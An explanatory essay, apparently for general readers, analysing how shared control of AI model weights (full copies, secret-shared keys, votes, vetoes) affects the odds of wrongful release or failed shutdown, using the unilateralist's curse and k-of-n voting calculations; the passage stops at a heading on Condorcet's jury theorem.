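# Does sharing control of a powerful AI model among many parties make unilateral release more likely?

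## Four ways to share control of an AI model

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists of weights, which are numbers learned from data, and the software that runs them. Usually one company keeps the weights on its own servers and decides alone what to do with them. Under shared control, several organisations or people, called holders, each have a copy of the weights, a piece of a cryptographic key, a vote or a veto.

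People have proposed sharing control for different reasons. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) mentions partners who pool their data, computers or researchers and want to divide the profits, and a firm that lets an outsider share control to prove that it obeys a law. Others propose sharing because they worry about power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable acute misuse if their developers publish the weights, some could concentrate large amounts of power if the weights stay closed, and some might pose major risks either way.

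Sharing control of a dangerous model can increase the number of people who are able to release it on their own, or the number who must agree before anyone releases it. The effect depends on the rule for releasing the model and on how independently the holders actually judge and guard it.

### What control consists of

Controlling a model means having at least one of four powers: holding the weights, running them, changing them, and deciding who else may use them. A customer who types questions into a chatbot has none of these in any lasting sense, because the company can close the account at any time. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, classify access by which parts of a model a developer shares, with which group, and in which style: sampling its outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or modifying it directly. A company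 can let the public sample a model's outputs and an auditor inspect its internals without sharing any control over release.

Anyone with a usable copy of the weights has all four powers, provided they can pay for the computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, so the danger of deliberate misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

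Deployment covers every way of putting a model to use: hosting it for customers, running it privately, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Unlike hosting, publishing can't be undone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a host can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards and switch the model off, but a developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A single release anywhere is therefore final, while a shutdown has to succeed everywhere the model is held.

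### Copies, key shares, votes and vetoes

Suppose five universities train a model together and each keeps the full weights. They may sign a contract that forbids any of them to publish without the consent of the other four, but it only lets them sue after the weights are uploaded. In practice they have an any-one rule, where a single holder can decide to release the model. This exposes them to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for all. Repairs and recalls, however, require all five to cooperate. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem for open models, where a fix helps only if downstream developers choose to install it, whereas the host of a model can roll out a fix to every user.

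The universities could instead encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key into five shares, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it. This technique is called secret sharing, and the rule is k-of-n, with k = 3 and n = 5. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced it with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock.

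Shamir used arithmetic instead of padlocks. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and two holders must combine their shares to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a randomly chosen slope, say 3. Each holder gets one point on the line, at height 10 for position 1, 13 for position 2 and 16 for position 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single point could lie on a line crossing the axis at any height. If three holders must combine, the dealer uses a parabola, and if k must combine, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Shamir works with whole numbers modulo a prime, which wrap around like hours on a clock, so every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with k − 1 shares.

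With an AI model, however, whoever reassembles the key and decrypts the weights has a full copy, which puts the holders back under the any-one rule. In Shamir's own example, a company whose cheques need three executives relies on a device that rebuilds the signing key from three cards, signs, and destroys the key. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a stronger method in which each holder computes with their own share and only the partial results are combined, so the whole key need never exist in one place while it is in use. The field is still settling, and in January 2026 *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asked cryptographers for reference designs.

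Doing the same for a whole model is harder than for a key. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define shared model governance as a set-up in which training or running a model requires the agreement of all parties, and they go through the candidate techniques:

- The parties can each take a different part of the weights, an idea that *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) put forward because it adds little computation. How costly it would be for one party to rebuild the missing parts is then an open question for the design.
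- They can compute on encrypted or secret-shared weights, though even the best methods that Reuel and colleagues cite slow a model down about a hundredfold.
- They can load the model into a secure enclave, a chip with a key sealed inside it that decrypts data only within itself and can prove which program it is running. Reuel and colleagues still called this use hypothetical.

A small trial has tested part of the enclave idea. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic to evaluate a model inside an enclave. The enclave held the model and a set of biology questions so that neither side could see the other's material, and the evaluation ran in under two hours. The model was GPT-2, an old one that anyone can download,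 and the parties jointly controlled only this one evaluation, not any decision about release.

A multisig, a close relative of the shared key, is a cryptographic account that moves assets only when a set number of separate keys have signed. For example, three directors might each hold a complete key, and any two signatures would release the funds. Because each director has a separate key, outsiders can see who signed, which Brandão and colleagues mention as a gain in accountability. When holders instead sign jointly with pieces of one key, the signature can look like any other and hide who took part. A multisig can control money by itself, but it controls a model only if the machine that holds the weights is built to require the signatures.

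Voting lets larger groups share control. The best-known examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members control their funds and software by voting. A DAO's rules and treasury sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). In many DAOs, a member proposes a payment, the others vote, and the program pays automatically if enough of them take part and approve, according to *What are DAOs?*, a guide by the Ethereum blockchain project. Members can usually vote to change the rules too. Vitalik Buterin's early definition, quoted in the *Internet Policy Review* entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, gives them the right to spend the entity's money and modify its code. Voting rights mostly come with tokens, many of which anyone can buy.

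A comparable scheme for a model might give a hundred people one vote each on whether an enclave may run it for a new purpose. Control would then depend largely on who carries out the result. The Ethereum guide describes DAOs in which thousands of people vote, but 5 to 20 trusted members hold the funds in a shared account and carry out the decision. IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* presents such accounts, along with built-in delays, as a human check on automatic execution. They do provide that check, but the signers could also refuse to carry out a vote that passed or, if enough of them agreed, spend the money without a vote. Counting the voters therefore gives a misleading picture of who is in control.

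Every party that holds a veto must consent. For example, a company might keep the weights in an enclave that runs them only if the company, a regulator and an ethics committee all approve, which is a unanimity (n-of-n) rule. Vetoes can also be added to another rule. In Nouns, one of the DAOs in the Ethereum guide, a transaction goes ahead if it meets a quorum and wins a majority, unless the founders veto it.

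| Arrangement | Approvals needed for release | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 1 | 5 |
| Five key shares, any three unlock | 3 | 3 |
| A hundred equal votes, simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Three vetoes | 3 | 1 |

### How a dangerous deployment happens, and how a good one fails

A wrongful release is a deployment whose true effect is harmful. Unilateral action can cause one even if only one party makes a mistake. For example, one of the five universities might decide that the other four are too cautious and publish its copy.

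A quorum can also approve a release by mistake. For example, three of five key holders might turn their keys in good faith after reading the same reassuring but incorrect test report. The release would then go ahead even though every lock worked as designed.

The remaining route is capture, in which one party gains enough keys or votes to meet the threshold alone, by buying tokens, stealing shares or putting pressure on the people who have them. Some designs give one party enough shares from the start. Shamir describes a version of the cheque scheme in which an ordinary executive gets one share, a vice-president two and the president three. Every cheque requires three shares, so the president can sign alone. Capture is easiest when each party has a complete copy of the model, since a thief needs only the worst-guarded one.

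A safeguard against one of these risks may not protect against another. Raising the threshold from one holder to three prevents unilateral action, but it does not address the misleading test report.

The opposite failure is the wrongful block, in which too few holders approve a deployment, repair or shutdown that would have done good. Shamir wrote in 1979 that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. Under a k-of-n rule, k − 1 shares can fall into the wrong hands without exposing the key, and at best n − k holders can go missing without halting the work. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so for a given n, raising one lowers the other. With five holders and k = 3, the scheme tolerates two failures of either kind; with k = 5, it tolerates four thefts but no absences. Adding holders raises the total, but Brandão and colleagues caution that each extra share is another target and that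 a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security.

Blocking an action can also cause harm, because the action may be a shutdown. Suppose someone finds a dangerous fault in a running model, and switching it off takes three approvals out of five. If two holders are unreachable and one disagrees, the model keeps running. A group therefore needs to choose its rules for starting and stopping a model separately. It could reasonably require three approvals for release but let any single holder pause the model.

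### The comparison with one holder

None of these failures by itself counts against shared control, because a single holder can also misjudge a model, lose the weights to a thief or act in bad faith. A company may also lack the incentive to take care, particularly when, as Kembery and colleagues note, responsible choices conflict with its duties to shareholders.

A single holder can also be an organisation in which more than one person has a say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates the safety frameworks of a dozen developers, some of which specify who must approve a model. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, a model at the fourth of five risk levels needs the approval of a business unit leader, and one at the fifth needs that of an independent committee. These rules are voluntary, the company can rewrite them, and outsiders have so far done little to assess whether companies follow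 such rules. Still, they make the baseline better than one executive deciding alone.

Shared control should be judged by comparing the group's error rate with that of a single company. A group of five holders that would wrongly release a model in one case out of a hundred is clearly better than a company that would do so in one out of twenty, but worse than one that would do so in one out of a thousand. The comparison also has to include wrongful blocks, because otherwise a group that never approves anything would look best.

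This is also why "many stakeholders" has no single effect on safety. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, a comment to a US government agency, illustrates it with one imaginary model in one enclave. In one version a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee share control, and any two of the three must approve each use. In another, millions of citizens may take part and any two of them suffice. The second has vastly more stakeholders, and by OpenMined's own account it would feel like open source, since somebody would nearly always say yes. (OpenMined added that the complete system did not yet exist.)

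The protection from shared control depends on how independent the holders are, as well as on the approval rule and the number of holders. Requiring three approvals out of five adds little protection if all five holders rely on one testing firm, or if three of them keep their shares with the same cloud provider. Holders who share information, software, staff or incentives can go wrong together, which is called correlated error. An enclave can introduce this problem even among holders who have nothing else in common, because they all trust the same chip. Reuel and colleagues report that independent testers had found numerous potential vulnerabilities in enclaves on ordinary processors, and that enclaves on AI chips had seen too little such testing for anyone to know how secure they were. A flaw in the enclave could defeat all five holders at once, however many approvals the rule requires.

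## Theory: when any one holder can act alone

Suppose again that five universities each keep a full copy of a model. All five want only what is best for the world and are equally good judges. They will still release a harmful model more often than one of them would if it held the only copy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect and calculated its size in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

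One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have imported rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea.

### The calculation

V is the true value of releasing the model, including everyone's gains and losses, so it is negative if the release does more harm than good. No holder knows V, so each forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error that averages zero and is independent of the other holders' errors. Each holder releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

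Take a harmful release, with V below zero. A holder misjudges it only if the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must exceed −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less, the chance that one holder misjudges the release is

p = 1 − F(−V).

The model stays private only if all N holders avoid the mistake. Each avoids it with probability 1 − p and, because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one holder releases the model is therefore

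P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1. Then F(1) is 0.841, so a single holder makes the mistake 15.9% of the time. With two holders the chance of a wrongful release is 29.2%, with four 49.9%, with five 57.8% and with twenty 96.8%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four agents. It falls just short with four and passes with the fifth.)

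With five holders, the chance of release is 84.2% at V = −0.5 and 10.9% at V = −2, so the any-one rule does worst when the harm is hard to see. V is measured in units of a holder's typical error, so even a disastrous release can have V = −1 if everyone's estimates are uncertain enough.

The any-one rule also has the advantage of making it less likely that the model is wrongly kept private. If V = +1, a single holder makes this mistake 15.9% of the time, while five holders all make it only about 0.01% of the time.

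### Why good motives do not help

The same arithmetic produces the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to each of them. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate wins, so the winner tends to overpay. With more bidders, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the field's true value.

Under the any-one rule, the most optimistic holder decides, just as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction. The highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, which is enough to make a release worth −1 look like a small gain. The calculation is the same whether the motive is profit, as for the bidder, or helping the world, as for the holder. It also doesn't require any holder to be biased. Each is as likely to estimate too low as too high, but only the highest estimate determines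 whether the model is released.

This is also why the usual argument for the wisdom of groups doesn't apply. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that a group's average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, if the members are right more often than not and err independently. The highest judgement in the group gets worse as the group grows. (Where each holder has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the error runs the other way.)

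### What the holders could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good, or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The table applies their assumptions to five holders deciding on two possible releases, one that would do harm and one that would do as much good.

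| What the five holders do | Harmful release goes ahead (V = −1) | Beneficial release fails (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| One designated holder decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All share their estimates and use the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Sharing information works best, but it also demands the most, because the holders must know who the others are, talk to them and report honestly. Talking can itself be dangerous, for example when the holders are deciding whether to reveal a hazardous discovery. People who have heard all the same facts may also still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people cannot knowingly disagree if they have the same starting beliefs, but real organisations seldom do.

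Each holder can adopt a higher threshold for release without communicating with the others. A holder's decision matters only if nobody else releases the model, and if the others have all looked at it and held back, that is evidence that the holder is too optimistic. The holder then releases the model only if doing so still looks worthwhile after allowing for this evidence. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best threshold for a case in which V follows a standard normal distribution, so that releases are as likely to be good as bad. A lone holder should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two holders and to 1 with four. The same equation gives about 1.13 for five.

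But a holder can't find the right threshold without knowing how many other holders there are, how far off estimates usually are, how good such releases tend to be, and that the others are applying the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this will usually be infeasible for people.

Evidence from auctions supports their doubt. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with the bids in a 1994 experiment by the economists Holt and Sherman. In one version, an accepted bid was a bad sign about the object's value. Buyers who allowed for this should have bid about 3.00, and buyers who ignored it completely should have bid 3.56. The actual average was 3.78. In a version without this problem, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the correct 2.00, so the buyers weren't simply reckless. An AI company would presumably deliberate longer than an experimental participant, but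 it would have to make the same kind of inference.

The simplest remedy is to designate one holder to decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a norm that only the tallest person able to act may do so. The norm works only if everyone knows who that is and obeys it. It removes the unilateralist's curse, but the group's decision is then no wiser than one holder's, and the group has no protection if that holder is biased.

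A majority vote is much better, because one wildly optimistic holder can't decide the outcome alone, but the holders have to organise the vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour, though this works less well if holders overestimate how many others agree with them.

Groups have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research. This is encouraging, but the scientists agreed only to wait some months, not to give up the work permanently.

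It is less clear who should vote on releasing an AI model. A vote among those who have the weights leaves out anyone who decided such a model was too dangerous to build, which skews the vote towards release. It also leaves out the millions of people a release would affect. And a holder might vote while intending to release the model whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise each of these problems for group decisions in general and leave them unresolved.

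The figures in the table apply only if everyone complies with the vote. But each university still has its copy afterward, and the one that most wants to release the model is also the most tempted to ignore the result. Key shares avoid this weakness, because a holder who loses the vote has nothing usable to release.

### Does history count against the argument?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to their principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

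They have several replies. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, as a gambler can win with a foolish bet. A long run of separate lucky bets would be hard to believe, but the draft points out that the history of science may amount to one big bet on innovation that happened to pay off. Or people may have been so deferential in the past that the curse helped by pushing them the other way. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing it makes sense only where that deference has gone.

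A 2017 blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already be correcting for the unilateralist's curse without knowing it, if they conform more than they would after thinking a problem through alone. A deliberate policy of conformity would then overcorrect. That could well be true in everyday life, but it would be a coincidence if instinct supplied the right correction for both five laboratories and fifty, since the threshold for acting has to rise with the number of holders.

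Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, arguing that acting alone usually does far more good than harm. Hornbein's examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. Hornbein adds that dissenters already face punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. Hornbein thinks that in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor.

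How much this matters depends on how good the possible releases are on average. The table below extends the same calculation to many possible releases, whose values vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder releases whenever its own estimate of the value is positive. Each entry is the average gain per release considered.

| Average value of the releases considered | One holder | Five holders, any-one rule |
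|---|---|---|
| +1 (most are good) | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 0 (half are good) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| −1 (most are harmful) | −0.02 | −0.22 |

So Hornbein has a point about fields where most new ideas do good. There the any-one rule beats a single decision-maker, because it lets through good ideas that one person would have rejected. It does worse than a single decision-maker where good and bad ideas are equally common, and badly where most are harmful. The track record of science as a whole therefore isn't enough to decide whether five parties should each be able to release a powerful AI model. That depends on whether such releases usually turn out well and how bad the worst ones are. The calculation also uses a bell curve, which leaves little room for rare catastrophes, so it overstates the case for the any-one rule wherever those are a serious possibility.

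One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly argued that acting alone may suddenly stop being good, because some new technologies could do irreversible damage to the whole world. Another replied that people in every age could have said this about their own time. That is fair, but releasing weights for anyone to download is irreversible whether or not our age is special.

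Whistle-blowers are the hardest case for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the documents said. But the outsiders hadn't read the documents, and letting them do so would itself have been the leak. The 2013 draft suggests imagining how they would vote if they had read them. This leaves a determined leaker largely free to assume that the public would vote for release.

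For AI models, a better answer is to distinguish releasing a model from reporting a problem with it. An employee who tells a regulator that a model is dangerous has not released its weights, so a group can forbid any single holder to publish the model while protecting anyone who reports a problem. This doesn't fully resolve the worry. The draft also mentions a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if any boss can break with the others. Companies that kept a useful model to themselves for profit would be a milder case.

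In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the mathematics and asks where the curse matters in practice. Many institutions already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly toxic malaria drug should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try things that most people expect to fail. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where such protections are missing: in rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three.

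Governments have since written a good deal of AI regulation, but there is still no later stage of testing after someone publishes the weights. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American controls on chips cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that Chinese rules for AI services cannot recall copies held abroad. If the five holders are in different countries, the most permissive country may in effect decide for all of them.

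### Shared errors and selfish motives

The calculation assumes that the holders err independently. If they all rely on the same testing firm and its error is their only error, five holders release a harmful model 15.9% of the time, the same as a single holder. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the release rate is about 41%, compared with 57.8% for independent errors.

Correlation between holders' errors therefore weakens both the curse and its remedies. Sharing estimates reduces the risk to 1.3% when the errors are independent, but only to about 10% when the correlation is 0.5. One commenter on Hornbein's post gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but reflects only one opinion. Similarly, a holder who sees four others reach the same conclusion from the same test report learns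 much less than they would from four independent assessments.

Selfish motives change the problem more fundamentally. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. By rough estimates, this would cost about eight billion dollars a year, so a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everybody.

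This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The country may be right that it will benefit, even though others suffer. A holder that would gain money or prestige from releasing a model, and bear little of the damage, is in the same position. Neither better information nor a personal threshold meant to correct for honest error will stop either one from acting. Weitzman proposes a binding vote in which increasing geoengineering requires a supermajority, while a minority is enough to reduce it. He proves that this gives the best outcome in his model, under assumptions he calls very strong.

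Distrust can have a similar effect even on people who fear disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If a developer believes its safety work is better than its rival's, greater fear of a catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. Bostrom and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Holders of the same weights may differ less in safety than rival laboratories do, but a holder who expects a careless partner to release the model could still decide to release a better-guarded version first.

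### If others will soon have the capability anyway

A holder who wants to release a model may also argue that keeping it private achieves little, because other people will soon build, steal or download something just as good. Commey examines this argument with a mathematical model of one laboratory deciding how to release its weights.

The answer depends on whom the delay affects. Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get; and defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would add the same share of the group's capability at that point, since the rest would have arrived anyway.

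Commey's illustrative rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release adds 39% of the model's full usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. It adds nearly all of it for opportunists, who have almost no other route. "They will have it anyway" is therefore a fair argument about sophisticated adversaries but a poor one about opportunists. It can fail even for sophisticated adversaries if they find substitutes much more slowly than defenders do. At rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release gives the adversaries 3.7 times as much extra capability as the defenders after one year.

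If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one does not reduce that state's capability. Commey shows that the case for release then depends on whether the gains to defenders and other users outweigh the extra casual misuse and the drawback of never being able to recall the weights.

Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey stresses that these figures are not probabilities. Keeping control was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 7.7% with a narrower one. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter of the range where adversaries get substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they get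 them fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. The number of casual misusers a release would create seems to matter at least as much as how soon a rival state catches up.

Good measurements of this are scarce. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models perform about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That supports the idea that others catch up quickly, but published models are not always usable. For example, the developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

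The argument is weaker still when several parties hold the same model. Commey adds up the routes by which an adversary might get a substitute, including leaks and theft, and every extra copy adds another. If each copy leaked independently at a hypothetical rate of 0.1 per year, going from one copy to five would raise the rate at which adversaries get a substitute from 0.95 to 1.35 per year and cut their average wait from about thirteen months to nine. A holder who then says the model will get out anyway may be right, but partly because so many parties hold it.

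Each holder's judgement of V also depends on an estimate of how soon rivals will catch up. The holder who most overestimates their speed will see the least point in waiting, and under an any-one rule that holder's judgement determines whether the model is released.

An any-one rule also makes it hard to give defenders a head start. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy gives selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. They then have about a 72% chance of putting protections in place before either adversaries find a substitute or the model is released publicly. Commey assumes that the laboratory can keep to this schedule. Five universities with full copies could promise the same delay, but if one of them published after three months, the chance would fall to about 42%.

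## Theory: when several holders must agree

If the five universities replace their full copies with key shares, one optimistic holder can no longer release the model alone. Under a k-of-n rule, a harmful release goes ahead only if at least k holders misjudge it.

### Counting the approvals

Let p again be the chance that one holder misjudges a harmful release, and suppose the holders err independently. The chance that exactly j of the n holders approve is C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders from n. Adding up the cases with k or more approvals gives

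P(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n.

For a harmful release with V = −1, each holder approves with probability p = 15.9%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten possible trios, and each has a 0.28% chance of approving while the other two holders refuse. The chance of exactly three approvals is therefore 2.8%, and including four or five approvals brings the total chance of release to 3.1%. For a beneficial release with V = +1, each holder approves with probability 84.1%, and the same calculation gives the chance that the release passes.

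| Approvals required, out of five | Harmful release goes ahead (V = −1) | Beneficial release goes ahead (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |
| One holder alone | 15.9% | 84.1% |

A 2-of-5 rule, which allows release when any two of five holders agree, lets through more harmful releases than a single holder would. A given pair wrongly agrees to release the model only 2.5% of the time, but five holders form ten pairs, and any one of them can release it.

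The risk therefore depends on the number of holders as well as the number of approvals required. If a group keeps its threshold at three while admitting new members, the risk rises from 3.1% with five holders to 16.0% with nine, which is about the same as with one holder. With twenty holders, it reaches 64%.

### Choosing the threshold

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) applied this formula to firms choosing projects. What they call a hierarchy follows the unanimity rule, because each level passes a project upward only if it approves. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it, which is the any-one rule. A committee can set its threshold anywhere in between.

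The best threshold depends on how common harmful proposals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one ratio by multiplying the odds that a proposal is harmful by how bad a wrongful release is relative to a wrongful block. For example, if harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common and a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the ratio is 10.

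Suppose each of five holders misjudges 15.9% of beneficial proposals and 15.9% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold from three approvals to four changes the outcome only when exactly three holders approve. This happens with 15.0% of beneficial proposals and 2.8% of harmful ones, so the stricter rule is better only if the ratio is above 5.3. By the same reasoning, requiring unanimity is better only if the ratio is above about 149. Above roughly 4,200, even five approvals are too little evidence, and the group should never release anything.

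Sah and Stiglitz find that a simple majority is best when both kinds of error are equally likely and the ratio is 1. As a committee grows, its best threshold rises by less than one approval for each new member. If the two error rates are equal, the increase is about one approval for every two new members.

These results assume that the holders are equally able, err independently, want the same outcome and report only yes or no. The calculation also leaves out the effort of evaluating a model. A hierarchy can take less, because a single refusal ends the process. Five holders who consider a harmful release one after another make 1.2 evaluations on average, whereas a committee always makes five. But a hierarchy is the slowest to approve anything, which could matter for an urgent repair.

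In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. But they were studying business projects, and a firm can usually survive a bad investment. With a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, the possible loss is much larger relative to the possible gain.

### The veto problem

If all five holders must agree, they block a beneficial release 57.8% of the time, exactly as often as they approve a harmful one when any one of them can release the model alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release from death if everything in the world wept for him. Everything except one giantess wept, so he was not released.

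A personal threshold can correct for excessive vetoes as well as for the curse. If each of the five holders vetoed the release only when it estimated the release's value at below −1.13, wrongful blocks would fall from 57.8% to 8.0%, while wrongful releases would rise from 0.01% to 5.1%.

A holder may also block a release out of self-interest. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a group in which any member can veto a proposal, and proposals differ in how much they demand. Each member vetoes any proposal that demands more than its limit, so the lowest limit binds the whole group. The proposer can get agreement by asking for less. Holders of an AI model might bargain in the same way, with the most reluctant one insisting on stronger safeguards or a larger share of the profits.

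Van Elteren and Kleshnina also studied the Antarctic Treaty, whose consultative members can each block a decision. In 2025 the members adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. This was fairly typical: among 366 proposals submitted since 1991, members adopted 80% of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were first submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. New proposals may simply be more contentious or less well prepared, and there is no comparison with a similar body that decides by majority, so the figures don't show how much of the gap the veto causes. The gap still fits the worry that a group can keep updating old safeguards while failing to agree on new ones.

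The treaty members decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody objects. Under a 5-of-5 key scheme, every holder has to act, so a holder who is asleep or has lost a key blocks the decision just as one who disagrees would. A consensus rule avoids this problem, but silence counts as consent even from a holder who never read the test report.

### Separate rules for starting and stopping

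A veto lets any one holder block a change, so it can keep an unreleased model private, but it can also prevent the other holders from shutting down a model that is already running.

Suppose the five holders host a model together and find signs of a fault serious enough that they should shut it down. Each holder recognises this 84.1% of the time. If any one holder can stop the model, they almost certainly will. If three must agree, they shut it down 96.9% of the time, and if all five must agree, they do so only 42.2% of the time. If a group that chose unanimity to prevent a reckless release used the same rule for shutdown, it would leave a faulty model running more often than not.

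Letting any holder switch the model off permanently would shut down too many sound models, since at least one of the five will wrongly want to stop a sound model 57.8% of the time. The group could instead let any holder pause the model for a few days, after which it restarts unless three vote to keep it off. If nobody changes their mind, a sound model is paused 57.8% of the time but stays off only 3.1% of the time. A faulty model is almost always paused, and stays off 96.9% of the time. The group would also have to limit repeated pauses, because a holder who can renew a pause indefinitely can keep the model off alone.

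This works only if pausing the model does little harm. If hospitals rely on the model, a pause could do serious harm within hours, so the group might want to require two holders to agree to it.

Some courts have long used different thresholds for different verdicts. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law. It could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict. Weitzman's voting scheme for geoengineering similarly requires a supermajority to increase the cooling but only a minority to reduce it.

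### Condorcet's jury theorem and its conditions

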